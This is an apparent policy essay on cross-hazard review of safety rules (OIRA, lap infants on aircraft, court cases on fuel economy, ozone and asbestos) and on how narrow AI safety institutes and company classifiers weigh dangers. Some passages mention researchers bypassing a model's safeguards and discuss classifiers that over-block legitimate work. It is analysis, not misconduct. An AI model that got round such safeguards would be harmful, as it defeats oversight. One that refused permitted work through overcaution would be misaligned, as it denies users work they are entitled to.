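The change has affected at least three agencies. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* reports that in May 2025 OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982. CPSC now accepts that White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis binds it, and voted in August 2025 to send OIRA a proposed standard for e-scooter and e-bike batteries. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks how long the reviews take, reported in June that the nuclear regulator also had to submit its rules and guidance.

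OIRA review could help with Whipple and Sunstein's complaint about nuclear rules and coal pollution, because OIRA can ask about both. But former OIRA officials told Communications Daily (*Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome*, 2025) that agencies could expect comments on how well a rule fits the president's agenda, as well as on its costs and benefits. The process is also awkward for a commission, because its members may want to edit a rule before they vote on it, but White House guidance forbids substantive changes after review.

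The arrangement may not last, because it rests on a presidential order that a later president could revoke. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (January 2026) also noted that most of Trump's extensions of presidential power faced legal challenges. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* (2026), published by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, Owens urged Congress to write the review requirement into law.

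### Repeal quotas and code freezes

Some governments try to limit the cost of rules without comparing it with the benefits. President Trump's Executive Order 14192, issued in January 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It also sets a regulatory budget, which caps the total cost of new rules minus the savings from repeals. Owens reports that two independent agencies alone cut regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

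A regulatory budget makes officials treat other people's money as scarce without requiring them to put a price on a life. But because it ignores benefits, repealing a valuable rule earns as much credit as repealing a useless one with the same cost. Britain's campaign against red tape before Grenfell had a similar fault. CPSC would have to repeal ten rules to adopt its generator standard, even though the standard would bring $7 in benefits for each dollar of cost. An agency can start with rules that few people would miss, such as the two on citizens' band radio antennas in CPSC's list of candidates for change or withdrawal. Once those run out, it can adopt a good new rule only by repealing a good old one.

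A code freeze is even simpler. In 2025 California barred most changes to its residential building standards until June 2031, with exceptions such as emergency safety measures. Australia's federal government announced a similar pause on residential changes to the national code until mid-2029, except for essential safety and quality changes.

A freeze lets builders reuse designs and saves them from learning new rules every three years. A freeze is also harder to manipulate than a cost estimate. But it keeps old requirements in place even when they are expensive. California's freeze may preserve the second-stairway rule, even though the legislature imposed the freeze to make housing cheaper.

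## Cross-hazard review

Cross-hazard review means checking how a safety measure affects dangers other than the one it targets. The reviewer is usually someone outside the body proposing the measure. Cost-benefit analysts convert deaths, delays and building costs into money, whereas a cross-hazard reviewer compares the dangers directly. If a rule prevents ten deaths by fire and causes twelve on the roads, the reviewer can conclude that it does more harm than good without assigning a monetary value to a life.

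This makes the review acceptable to people who object to pricing lives, and usable where a law bars the regulator from considering cost. It is also a more limited test, since England's second staircases create little obvious physical danger and so could pass despite costing more than £600 million for each death prevented. The reviewer also still needs a common measure when the harms differ. Adding up deaths is simple, but comparing a death in a crash with years of illness requires a judgement that a single total can hide.

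### Infant seats on aircraft

Since 1953, American rules have let children under two fly on an adult's lap. *Collective Wisdom* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes crash simulations with child-sized dummies, in which the child slides forward into the next row and the adult folds on top. In 1995 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require restraints for these children (*No Child Left Unbuckled*, AIN, 2010).

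The FAA told Congress the same year that requiring child seats would probably do more harm than good. Parents would have to buy an extra ticket, and the FAA expected about 20 percent of families to drive instead, which is far more dangerous than flying. It estimated that over ten years the seats would save at most five children, but total deaths would rise by 82. The NTSB replied that the FAA had exaggerated how many families would drive, and by 2003 the FAA was planning to require the seats after all.

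Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families would have to switch to cars for a rule requiring child seats on planes to kill more people than it saved. They used an average of 27.7 deaths per 100 million passenger boardings. About 30 percent of these deaths, or 8.3, happened in crashes that someone survived, and they assumed that a child seat would help only in those crashes. They also assumed that an infant in a seat has half the average passenger's risk of dying in such a crash, and an infant on a lap has 1.25 times the average. The difference is three-quarters of 8.3, so seats would prevent about 6.2 deaths per 100 million infant boardings. With 6.5 million infant boardings a year, the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths annually.

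For families who switched, Newman and colleagues assumed 300 miles of extra driving in place of each flight. They also assumed that parents with a small child in the car drive much more safely than average, with about 0.3 times the usual risk per mile. For a family of three, these figures imply about 198 road deaths per 100 million flights replaced. The family also avoids about 83 deaths by not flying, so the net loss is 115. The rule breaks even when the share of families who switch is

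6.2 ÷ (198 − 83) = 5.4 percent.

| Assumption | Break-even share of families switching |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.4% |
| 200 miles of driving per flight replaced | About 13% |
| Families have one-fifth of the average driving risk | About 12% |
| Families have the average driving risk | About 1% |

Newman and colleagues concluded that the threshold was about 5 to 10 percent and unlikely to exceed 15 percent. They didn't estimate how many families would switch, which the FAA and the NTSB disagreed about. If the FAA's estimate of 20 percent was right, the paper's main figures imply roughly one extra death a year, far fewer than the FAA had predicted but still enough for the rule to do more harm than good.

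Even if no families switched to driving, an extra fare of $200 would bring the cost of each death prevented to about $1.3 billion, so a cost-benefit analyst would hardly have needed to know how many would switch. But an argument from cost was unlikely to persuade people who wanted to protect babies. The American Academy of Pediatrics had called for a requirement in 2001 without estimating its cost or the number of lives it would save, and said no data supported the concern about driving. In an editorial published with the study, Bishai (2003) contrasted identifiable tragedies in the air with a larger number of predictable car crashes.

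In 2005 the FAA decided not to require child safety seats on aircraft. Its head, Marion Blakey, said the reason was the danger of pushing families on to the roads, according to Shackelford's *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft* (2005). The NTSB publicly objected and later closed its recommendation, recording the FAA's response as unacceptable.

The case against the rule has since grown stronger because flying has become much safer. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) found only three infant deaths in 32 years that a seat would have prevented, and none in the last 17 years. It estimated that the rule would raise the average family's fares by 45 percent and lead 14 percent of families to drive instead. Those families would drive an extra 6.4 billion miles over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, about 72 people would die, while the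 rule would save perhaps one infant. On these figures, the rule would do more harm than good even if only one family in 500 switched to driving.

The 14 percent is still a guess. The FAA assumed that a third of families would drive on trips of less than 500 miles, partly because 95 percent of all travellers already do. But families who fly such distances have already decided against driving, so they may be less willing to switch than the average traveller. Even so, the FAA would have to be wrong by a factor of about 70 for the rule to prevent as many deaths as it causes. Counting injuries would probably make the rule look worse, because serious injuries are about 80 times as common as deaths in road travel but rarer than deaths in air travel.

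Some alternatives would protect infants without a full extra fare. In 1995 the FAA found that letting parents use an empty seat next to them for free would work far better than a requirement. That helps less now that planes are fuller, but airlines can also cut the price of the infant's seat. Virgin Atlantic introduced its own infant seat in 2008. It lends the seat for free and recommends that parents book a discounted place for it.

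The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, has continued to call for a requirement, according to CHOP's *Child Passenger Safety Beyond Passenger Vehicles*. As of September 2026, babies could still fly on laps. Kaufman (2026), in *Allow Carriers on Planes*, praised the FAA for considering the effects as a whole.

The FAA counted the road deaths even though it has no authority over roads, an encouraging sign that narrow agencies may look beyond their own hazard. But it was assessing an outside proposal, and the road deaths gave it a reason not to act. An agency may not look as hard for the side effects of a rule it wants.

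### Courts

American judges have sometimes forced agencies to consider side effects they had dismissed. In 1989 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) refused to relax the fuel-economy standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for 1990 cars. Critics argued that the standard led manufacturers to build smaller cars, which protect people less in a crash, but NHTSA denied that keeping it would make anyone less safe.

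In *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992), the D.C. Circuit majority broke the critics' argument into four steps. The fuel-economy standard constrains manufacturers, they respond partly by making smaller cars, buyers find it harder to get a large car, and small cars are more dangerous. NHTSA admitted the fourth step and hadn't coherently explained what was wrong with any of the others. The majority sent the decision back without ordering a weaker standard. It wrote that NHTSA could have accepted a loss of, say, 200 to 500 lives a year to save oil, provided it said so openly.

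The dissenting judge, Abner Mikva, thought NHTSA had explained itself well enough and that the majority was substituting its own view of the evidence. Ford, for example, had testified that it wouldn't change its plans for 1990 whatever NHTSA decided.

The first ruling made NHTSA defend its choice again, but the standard for cars stayed the same. In 1995 the court rejected a second challenge, according to ELR's *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1995). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2011), the free-market group that brought both cases, emphasises that the judges were still troubled by how NHTSA had handled safety. NHTSA's main job is to prevent road deaths, yet an agency can overlook even a danger that is its own responsibility when it is administering a law with a different purpose.

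The second case was about ground-level ozone, which damages people's lungs but also blocks a little of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In *American Trucking Associations v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA had to consider any such benefit when it set limits on ozone. EPA summarised the ruling as requiring it to assess ozone's net effect on health. EPA can't consider cost when it sets these limits, so the case shows that judges can require a cross-hazard review even where the law rules out a cost-benefit test. In 2003, EPA concluded that the evidence on ultraviolet light was too uncertain to justify a weaker limit, and left the limit unchanged.

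The asbestos case had much larger consequences. In 1989, EPA banned most asbestos products without assessing the dangers of what would replace them, although it knew that some likely substitutes caused cancer. It argued that it shouldn't delay action on a serious, well-understood danger to measure every alternative. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. The court didn't expect EPA to test every possible substitute, but once someone produced credible evidence that a likely one was dangerous, EPA had to compare its danger with that of asbestos.

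Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected the ban to prevent. Manufacturers were already fitting most new cars with asbestos-free brakes, which the judges accepted as safe. The judges worried about replacement brakes for older cars, whose braking systems had been designed for asbestos brakes. Engineers commissioned by EPA were unsure whether asbestos-free brakes would be safe in those cars.

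The judges had a point. EPA expected the brake ban to save just over 100 lives, after discounting, or about eight a year if spread over 13 years. About 45,000 Americans a year were dying in traffic, so a rise in those deaths of less than one in 5,000 would have cancelled the benefit. But no one could have measured such a small rise in advance, so a court that insisted on precise figures could have blocked the ban indefinitely.

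The substitutes were only one reason EPA lost. The judges also objected to the ban's cost and to EPA's failure to consider milder measures. Rothschild (2024) writes that people came to see the law as a dead letter during EPA's long retreat from banning chemicals after this defeat. In 2020 EPA again found that the main commercial form of asbestos posed an unreasonable risk, including in replacement brakes, and in 2024 it issued a rule banning that form.

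Opponents of regulation brought all three cases. Courts can review only the disputes that reach them, and a company facing a ban has more reason to sue than a driver whose brakes the ban might make worse. Courts also decide who is entitled to sue. In the asbestos case, the judges held that Canadian companies had no right to challenge the ban, and that EPA could ignore its effects abroad. A reviewer who waits for complaints will therefore tend to hear about the countervailing risks that help organised opponents of a rule.

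### Duties written into law

Congress has written a narrow version of cross-hazard review into the Safe Drinking Water Act. EPA normally sets the limit on a contaminant as close as feasible to the level that would harm no one. Since 1996, EPA has been able to set a different limit if the treatment needed to meet the usual one would increase other contaminants in the water or interfere with the treatment that removes them. It must then choose the limit that minimises the overall health risk, balancing the contaminants against each other.

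This clause suits trade-offs like the one between infection and cancer in chlorinating water. The same agency regulates both risks, and the same people drink the water, so the risks are unusually easy to compare. But the clause covers only risks from drinking water. If a treatment chemical endangered the workers who handled it, the clause wouldn't lead EPA to set a different limit.

Sunstein proposed that Congress amend the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, to require every agency to consider countervailing risks and minimise net risk. Until then, he wanted courts to let agencies weigh one risk against another unless Congress had clearly forbidden it, and to overturn decisions that increased total risk.

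A general duty would cover dangers that no one foresaw when drafting a particular law, but it would be much harder to apply. Agencies differ widely in how much risk they tolerate. A rule might reduce a danger that one agency must almost eliminate while increasing a danger that another may lawfully accept, and there would be no legal standard for comparing the two. Sunstein also accepted that people care about more than the number of deaths, including whether those at risk chose the danger and whether it could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to depart from a simple count, but they would give opponents of a rule many grounds to challenge it in court.

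### A central office

Breyer's remedy in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* was a small group of elite civil servants. They would follow a new and prestigious career path, working in several agencies to learn how each one operated, and then join a central office with authority across government. The office would set priorities among risks and coordinate the agencies' rules. It would resemble the White House's OIRA, but with more power, staff and scientific expertise.

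Senator Joseph Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" at the 1994 hearings on his nomination to the Supreme Court. Breyer had already answered this kind of objection in the book. He argued that agencies run by unelected officials make countless separate decisions about risk that the public can't follow, and that a central group could replace them with a few clear choices and publish its criteria. Zubler found this partly persuasive, but worried that Breyer had set no clear limit to the group's authority, since his examples of its possible work included deforestation in Madagascar.

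Sunstein wanted OIRA to treat reducing overall risk as one of its main missions and to coordinate agencies much more. This would be easier to arrange because OIRA already reviews important rules from many agencies.

But OIRA also reviews rules for their cost and their fit with the president's policies, so it may present one kind of objection as another. Congress's auditors suspected it of this in the 1992 dispute over workplace air contaminants. The career civil servants in Breyer's proposal would be better protected from such pressure, but their independence made the proposal look undemocratic. A central office that published its scientific findings and left the decision to elected politicians would avoid much of this problem.

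### Other agencies

A less ambitious remedy is to make an agency consult the body responsible for a danger that its actions might increase. In 1986 Congress told the federal regulator that licenses hydroelectric dams to give fish and wildlife equal consideration with power, and gave wildlife agencies a stronger role in its decisions. *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) found that the regulator paid more attention to the environment afterwards, and argued that pressure from the other agencies helped make the new duty effective.

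This suggests an answer to a problem in the case for narrow agencies, that staff often neglect duties outside their core mission. The dam regulator had a new duty and also had to deal with officials elsewhere whose careers depended on that duty. A fire authority might similarly take housing more seriously if it had to answer a housing ministry's comments.

Dams are a favourable case, however, because the harm to fish is easy to foresee and wildlife agencies already existed to speak up for them. Some dangers have no agency responsible for them. For others, it is unclear which of two agencies is responsible, and consultation can let each assume that the other is dealing with the danger. In the asbestos case, EPA consulted NHTSA about brakes, concluded that NHTSA would soon regulate the substitutes, and so declined to consider their safety itself. The judges replied that a rule NHTSA might make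 later couldn't justify a ban now, especially if the problem was technical and no regulation could solve it.

### Choices in designing a review

A review can itself cause deaths by delaying a good rule. Wiener therefore recommends minimising the sum of the burden of investigating side effects and the harm from those left unaddressed.

Suppose a rule would prevent 20 deaths a year for 20 years, so that delaying it six months for a review would lead to 10 deaths. The rule might also have a hidden side effect that would kill 15 people a year, or 300 in all, and that officials could remove by changing the design. The review is worthwhile if the chance of finding and fixing such a problem is more than 10 in 300, or about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a quick review can be worthwhile even if it seldom finds anything, and why a review lasting several years usually has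 to find a great deal to justify the delay.

**What triggers a review.** If every rule needs a full study of its side effects, most of the effort will go on rules with no important ones. Wiener describes the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects such as roads and dams, as an early response to countervailing risks. Full studies under the act took an average of about four and a half years in the 2010s. The Fifth Circuit's trigger, credible evidence from an interested party, saves time but favours parties that can pay for research. A short check of every important rule, followed by a full review only where a side effect could plausibly rival the benefit, would save time without relying on interested parties for evidence.

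The trigger should also cover decisions to repeal, weaken or delay a rule. Otherwise the review can only count against regulation, even though dropping a safety rule can create new dangers. For the same reason, reviewers should weigh ancillary benefits as carefully as countervailing risks.

The ozone and asbestos cases had opposite outcomes partly because of the burden of proof. In both, critics pointed to a plausible side effect that no one had measured well. EPA treated the uncertainty about ultraviolet light as a reason to keep its ozone limit, while the Fifth Circuit treated the uncertainty about brakes as a reason to overturn the asbestos ban. Requiring the agency to disprove every plausible danger lets opponents stop a rule by raising doubts, but if critics must prove the danger, a real one may go unnoticed until people die. It is fairer to require a best estimate and a range for both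 the side effect and the target hazard, which is often uncertain too.

Without a deadline, a reviewer who dislikes a rule can defeat it by never finishing the review. With a very short one, the reviewer may miss the problem or routinely ask for more time. For full environmental studies, Congress set a general limit of two years in 2023. If the rule goes ahead when time runs out, the reviewer has a reason to concentrate on the most serious dangers, but if the rule lapses, the reviewer can veto it by delaying.

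An agency can ignore a cross-hazard reviewer whose advice has no force, as the NTSB found after making 14 recommendations related to infants on laps. Reviewers with a veto can block good rules, and the more reviewers there are, the more good rules are lost. If five reviewers each independently block one good rule in ten, only 59 percent of good rules will survive. A veto also gives each reviewer the same narrow incentives as a single-hazard agency, since a wildlife office that can stop a dam doesn't have to answer for the lost electricity.

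A reviewer could instead have the power to demand a public answer, and to refer a serious disagreement to someone with wider duties, such as a minister. The decision then rests with someone who can weigh both dangers, although a minister who fears blame for the more visible one may still choose badly. Legislatures can also step in, as several American states did when they overrode fire code requirements for a second stairway, but they are more likely to do so when an organised group campaigns for it.

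## How narrow AI safety institutes are

Britain opened the first government institute for testing advanced AI models in November 2023, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Most concentrate on a few dangers, as a fire authority concentrates on fire. But they can usually only test and advise, and the American one also has duties to industry that a fire authority doesn't have.

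### What governments have told them to do

The British institute began with a wide scope. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed four areas for early tests: help from AI for people who want to do harm, such as hackers and weapon makers; harm to society, including bias, loss of privacy and psychological damage; weak safeguards; and loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. The institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

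In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission is to help governments gain a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

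The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and also looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

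But the US centre is also the AI industry's main contact in the federal government. It must resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries and help the United States dominate international standards. With these duties, it doesn't have a single-hazard mandate, even if it tests for only a few dangers. It is more like the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, so there is more reason to worry that it will be too lenient than too strict.

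The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. Under the AI Act of 2024, it supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. The act addresses "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025 lists four that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks.

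Some institutes still define safety more broadly. In 2024 Japan's AI Safety Institute published a testing guide that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety and security.

### What they actually do

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By July 2026 it had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and reached access agreements with the main developers, according to DSIT (2026). Much of this work fits the narrow description. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, covers what models can do in hacking, chemistry and biology.

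Some of the AI Security Institute's work goes well beyond weapons and hacking. It has run large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and published the study in the journal *Science*. Persuasive AI matters to security because fraudsters and foreign propagandists could use it, but so could charities and political parties. The institute also lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas.

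The institute has also warned ministers about loss of control. It wrote in a letter that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this was "highly uncertain". It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be good enough for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 and called for an international agreement on AI in 2027. The institute therefore has some political influence, though it cannot give orders.

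The US centre's work is also more varied than its list of demonstrable risks. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The initiative's aims include helping agents work together and encouraging people to adopt them, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The centre has also assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies, according to NIST. Those assessments serve both its duty to track foreign competition and its security work.

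Both bodies study a wider range of dangers than a fire authority does. The British institute is still narrow in that its seven examples of research areas include how well safeguards prevent misuse, but not what people lose when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Adding bias or any other danger to its remit wouldn't change that.

### The dispute over bias

In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to both Houses of the UK Parliament, Kyle argued that the institute's new name reflected what it had always worked on. Other parts of his department handled bias. The department ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and worked on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and do what their makers claim.

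Kyle's account of the past is doubtful. The institute's founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early tests, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, included bias among the risks it would explore. Kyle may still have been right about how staff spent their time, since a subject can be in a remit and get little attention.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the scope of its AI safety institute. He doubted anyone else had a plan to deal with it, and warned that scandals like those in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He feared the government would leave decisions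 about training data to the largest internet platforms (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the American research group AI Now, welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the dangers of using AI in defence, but worried that it would do so superficially and pass systems that weren't ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry. On this view, the institute could fail at security even with a narrow remit.

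Kyle had a reasonable case for dividing the work. An institute that had to measure both hacking and discrimination might well neglect discrimination, which is harder to test and depends heavily on how people use a model. The best-known scandals in Australia, over the recovery of welfare debts, and in the Netherlands, over the recovery of childcare benefits, involved fairly simple programs that officials used badly, so tests of the most advanced models wouldn't have caught them. British equality law also applies to employers who discriminate with the help of AI.

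However, Kyle's argument depends on another body doing the work, and the arrangement he described lasted about 17 months. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, moving the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, and online safety and disinformation to the department for culture and media. The UK government's announcement, *Machinery of Government changes*, didn't mention AI bias. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create uncertainty and "a loss of focus".

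The other bodies may also lack the institute's access. Companies let the institute examine models before release, but an equality regulator that receives a complaint years later can't easily do the same. The government could fix this by letting outside specialists run their own tests through the institute, without making the institute responsible for bias.

### The comparison with a fire authority

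| | American fire authority | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Fire | Weapons, hacking, crime, loss of control, manipulation | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Four named risks, plus other systemic risks |
| Access | By law | By agreement | By agreement | By law |
| Power to block | Can reject a building plan | None | None | Can act against a model through the Commission |
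| Duty to support industry or innovation | Usually none | None in its mission | Explicit | Among the aims of the AI Act |

The biggest difference between a fire marshal and the British institute is power. A builder has to show the marshal the plans, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

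An institute that depends on companies' goodwill could be too gentle with them, since a company that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. In the earlier model of how agencies set rules, this would raise the weight the institute gives to other people's costs, possibly above 1. A fire marshal faces much less of this pressure because the builder needs the marshal's approval.

The argument from blame is also weaker, because the UK institute gives no approvals that an inquiry could later examine. DSIT said from the start that the institute would not certify any system as "safe". But people might still ask why it gave no warning of a disaster, while few would complain about a warning that proved unnecessary. The institute therefore has some reason to exaggerate dangers in its advice. Exaggeration does little harm if ministers and companies weigh the advice against other considerations, but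 could do a lot if they simply follow it.

Fire authorities also have a long record of deaths to learn from. No one has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so the institutes test what models can do and try to infer the danger. AI-assisted cyberattacks are becoming easier to count. Burnham said that Britain had suffered more of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and that there was evidence AI had helped in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. As these incidents accumulate, it will be easier to blame officials for the attacks they fail to prevent.

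Testers often try to measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. The US centre published draft guidance on these tests in November 2026 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Uplift is the right thing to measure, for the same reason that a second stairway should get credit only for deaths that the first one wouldn't have prevented. But uplift alone can't tell anyone whether to release a model. The expected extra harm each year is

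number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm from each success.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a cyberattack that does $50,000 of damage when it works, and a model raises their success rate from 4 to 7 percent. Releasing the model leads to 30 more successful attacks and $1.5 million more damage a year. An uplift test measures only the increase of 3 percentage points. Someone else has to estimate the number of attempts, the damage from each successful attack, and how much good the model would do.

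They also have to consider what would happen if the company withheld the model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. If a similar open model appeared after the same delay, withholding the closed one would prevent only about $0.5 million to $0.9 million of damage in total. The dollar figures are invented, but they show how an accurate test can make a restriction look more useful than it is.

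Companies that pay for AI safeguards are also better organised than the future tenants who pay for a staircase. They employ lobbyists and know more about their models than the institutes do. They will therefore argue strongly about some of the costs, but they won't necessarily speak up for every user whom a safeguard turns away.

AI safety institutes most closely resemble the committees that write model fire codes, which shape the law without making it. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it could become the industry's standard. A shared tool saves everyone work and makes results easier to compare, but it could also spread one institute's choice of dangers to governments that never debated it.

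### How a test becomes a condition of release

The argument that single-hazard agencies go too far applies only weakly to bodies that just measure and advise, but more strongly once a company has to pass those bodies' tests to release a model or sell it widely. This can happen in several ways, only some of which require a new law.

In May 2026 the US centre signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. A company can walk away from them, but it may be unwilling to offend a government that buys its products and controls its exports. The September dispute over British access shows how a voluntary review can affect who sees a model and when.

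In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Working closer to people with wider duties might help the officials see downsides that a testing body would miss. But the move would also make it harder to tell whether an objection to a model was technical or political.

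**Company safety policies.** Several leading companies have published policies that tie their safeguards to test results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The AI Security Institute says its close work with companies lets it support their decisions about safety, so its findings could also lead to stricter safeguards. The company still decides, and it has a reason to limit the safeguards because it loses sales if it is too cautious. But it doesn't bear all of the losses that too much caution causes its users, or all of the harm from an attack.

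The US centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation body certify those firms. This would exceed the institute's remit as a security research body, so they think ministers should decide openly to widen that remit.

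A model that fails a government purchasing test can still be sold to everyone else. But a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions may build a single one to the government's standard, just as furniture makers used foam treated to meet California's standard throughout the United States. Ordinary users would then get safeguards that officials chose for government offices or power stations.

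**Law.** The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand information, test models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. A company that doesn't follow the code of practice has to show that it complies with the act in another way, much like an English developer who departs from Approved Document B.

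Of these bodies, the AI Office therefore has the powers most like a fire authority's, but its legal aims are much broader. The act is meant to support innovation as well as protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate. The office's staff could still come to take a narrower view, because they have four named risks to check and no similar list of the benefits a restriction might destroy.

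Britain has not gone that far. In October 2026 the government said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A duty to report incidents wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a model. At the same time, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control. If Parliament made that a legal duty, someone would have to decide what counted as adequate control, and the institute's tests would be the obvious evidence. Bills before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, which would raise the same question there.

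## Who bears the cost of narrow AI controls

When the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that screen requests and block or divert those they flag as dangerous. If a request seemed to be about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, because it had set them cautiously to release the model sooner. They triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

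Anthropic chose this control itself, but the US government soon intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers with no part in the dispute lost the model for 19 days and then had more of their work diverted.

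| Control in 2026 | Who chose it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's original classifiers | Anthropic | Biologists, chemists and security staff |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | US government, extended to all users by Anthropic | Everyone who used the model |
| Stricter cyber classifier | Anthropic, working with the government | Programmers |
| Limited release of the Mythos models | Anthropic, later with the government | Security teams that weren't selected |
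| Removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, a Chinese company | Security staff who use the model |
| Limits on cryptography research | The labs, under government pressure | Outside cryptographers |

AI safety institutes were testers in the Fable 5 case. The American centre tested both the old and the new safeguards, and the British institute made some progress towards a general method of bypassing the old ones. Their findings may have influenced the controls, but Anthropic and other parts of the US government decided what they would be.

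### How false alarms add up

An invented case shows why even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose people send a model 20 million legitimate requests and 200 harmful ones. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the legitimate requests and catches 95 percent of the harmful ones:

20,000,000 × 0.005 = 100,000 legitimate requests blocked

200 × 0.95 = 190 harmful requests blocked

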